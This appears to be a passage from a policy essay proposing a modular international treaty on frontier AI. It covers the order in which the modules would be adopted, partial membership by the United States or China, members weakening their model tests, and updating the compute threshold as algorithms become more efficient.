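The core text would define a frontier model as one that either exceeds a compute threshold or reaches agreed scores on tests of dangerous abilities. Members of the testing part and the compute module would vote together on the threshold and the scores. Their decisions would bind all of them, as decisions to speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances do. With separate definitions, a developer could have to report a model that nobody has to test.

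Sponsors would adopt the parts in this order:

1. They open the core text and the warnings part for signature together, since nearly every government can accept them.
2. Within a year they add common methods and technical lessons, both of which can start with work that national institutes already do.
3. They open the testing part once several laboratories have tested the same models and reached similar results.
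4. They open compute reporting as soon as its text is ready, even if the testing part is unfinished.

Talks on all the modules should start at the same time, because compute reporting will take the longest to negotiate. Each module can go ahead before the others are finished, which avoids the Pandemic Agreement's mistake of making one part wait for another. This gives up some leverage, since a state can accept the warnings and refuse the rest. The design keeps some leverage by making other benefits conditional. States receive lessons only if they share their own, recognition only if they require tests, and compute figures only if they report theirs.

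### The United States or China joins only incident sharing

If the United States or China joined only the incident module, the warnings would still work, and members could still test models from that country's developers before allowing their sale. Compute reporting could start without China but not without the United States, since the other countries hold far less than 75% of the world's AI compute. If the United States stayed out, those countries would have to rely on figures from developers that sell in their markets.

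The design doesn't try to solve this with a rule like the one in the CCW, under which every state would have to accept at least two modules, because that could keep China out. The United States might accept common test methods as its second module, because it already belongs to the network that develops them. China doesn't belong to it and might refuse. The two countries most likely to mistake an AI accident for an attack would then lose a channel between them.

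A full package would do better only if the absent country wanted the other parts enough to reveal its compute. Neither country seems to want them that much, and each would expect others to warn it of an emergency anyway. A political weakness remains, because a government could cite the incident module as proof that it takes AI safety seriously. The yearly declarations would at least show the public which modules it had refused.

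### A member weakens its tests

Suppose one member adopts a test that catches five of the ten dangerous models submitted each year, while the other members' tests catch nine. Mutual recognition could then allow four more dangerous models a year into every market.

Members can limit the damage with hidden-ability checks. With yearly checks, up to four extra models may get through before members notice, but quarterly checks reduce that to about one. A laboratory that failed would automatically lose recognition until it passed a new check. If members had to agree to suspend it, the laboratory's country could block the decision, or the others might excuse that country because it was a valuable market, as nuclear suppliers did with India.

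The suspension would cover only testing, so the country would still send and receive warnings, which matters more once its laboratories start approving dangerous models. Its developers would have to pay for tests elsewhere, so they would have a reason to press their government to restore the old standard.

### Capabilities outrun the compute threshold

If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a dangerous model that needs the threshold amount of compute today will need only a third of that in a year.

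| Time since members last changed the threshold | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| Six months | 58% of the threshold |
| One year | 33% |
| Two years | 11% |
| Four years | About 1% |

Members should therefore vote on the threshold every six months, without ratification. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets officials revise its threshold without a new law, as did President Biden's order and the Californian bill that the governor vetoed. So governments have already accepted this kind of delegation at home. Even with frequent votes, members can't anticipate a sudden advance like the transformer, which could put a dangerous model below the threshold.

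The test scores in the definition are a second way to catch such a model, but they should lead only to reporting and closer examination. A researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon.

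If a company trained an efficient model in secret and never submitted it for testing, members could not detect it through the compute threshold or the test scores. They might first hear of it through an incident report. The incident module should therefore require the developer to disclose the compute it used and to let evaluators test the model. If the model turned out to be dangerous and below the threshold, members would vote on a new threshold within weeks instead of waiting for the next scheduled review.
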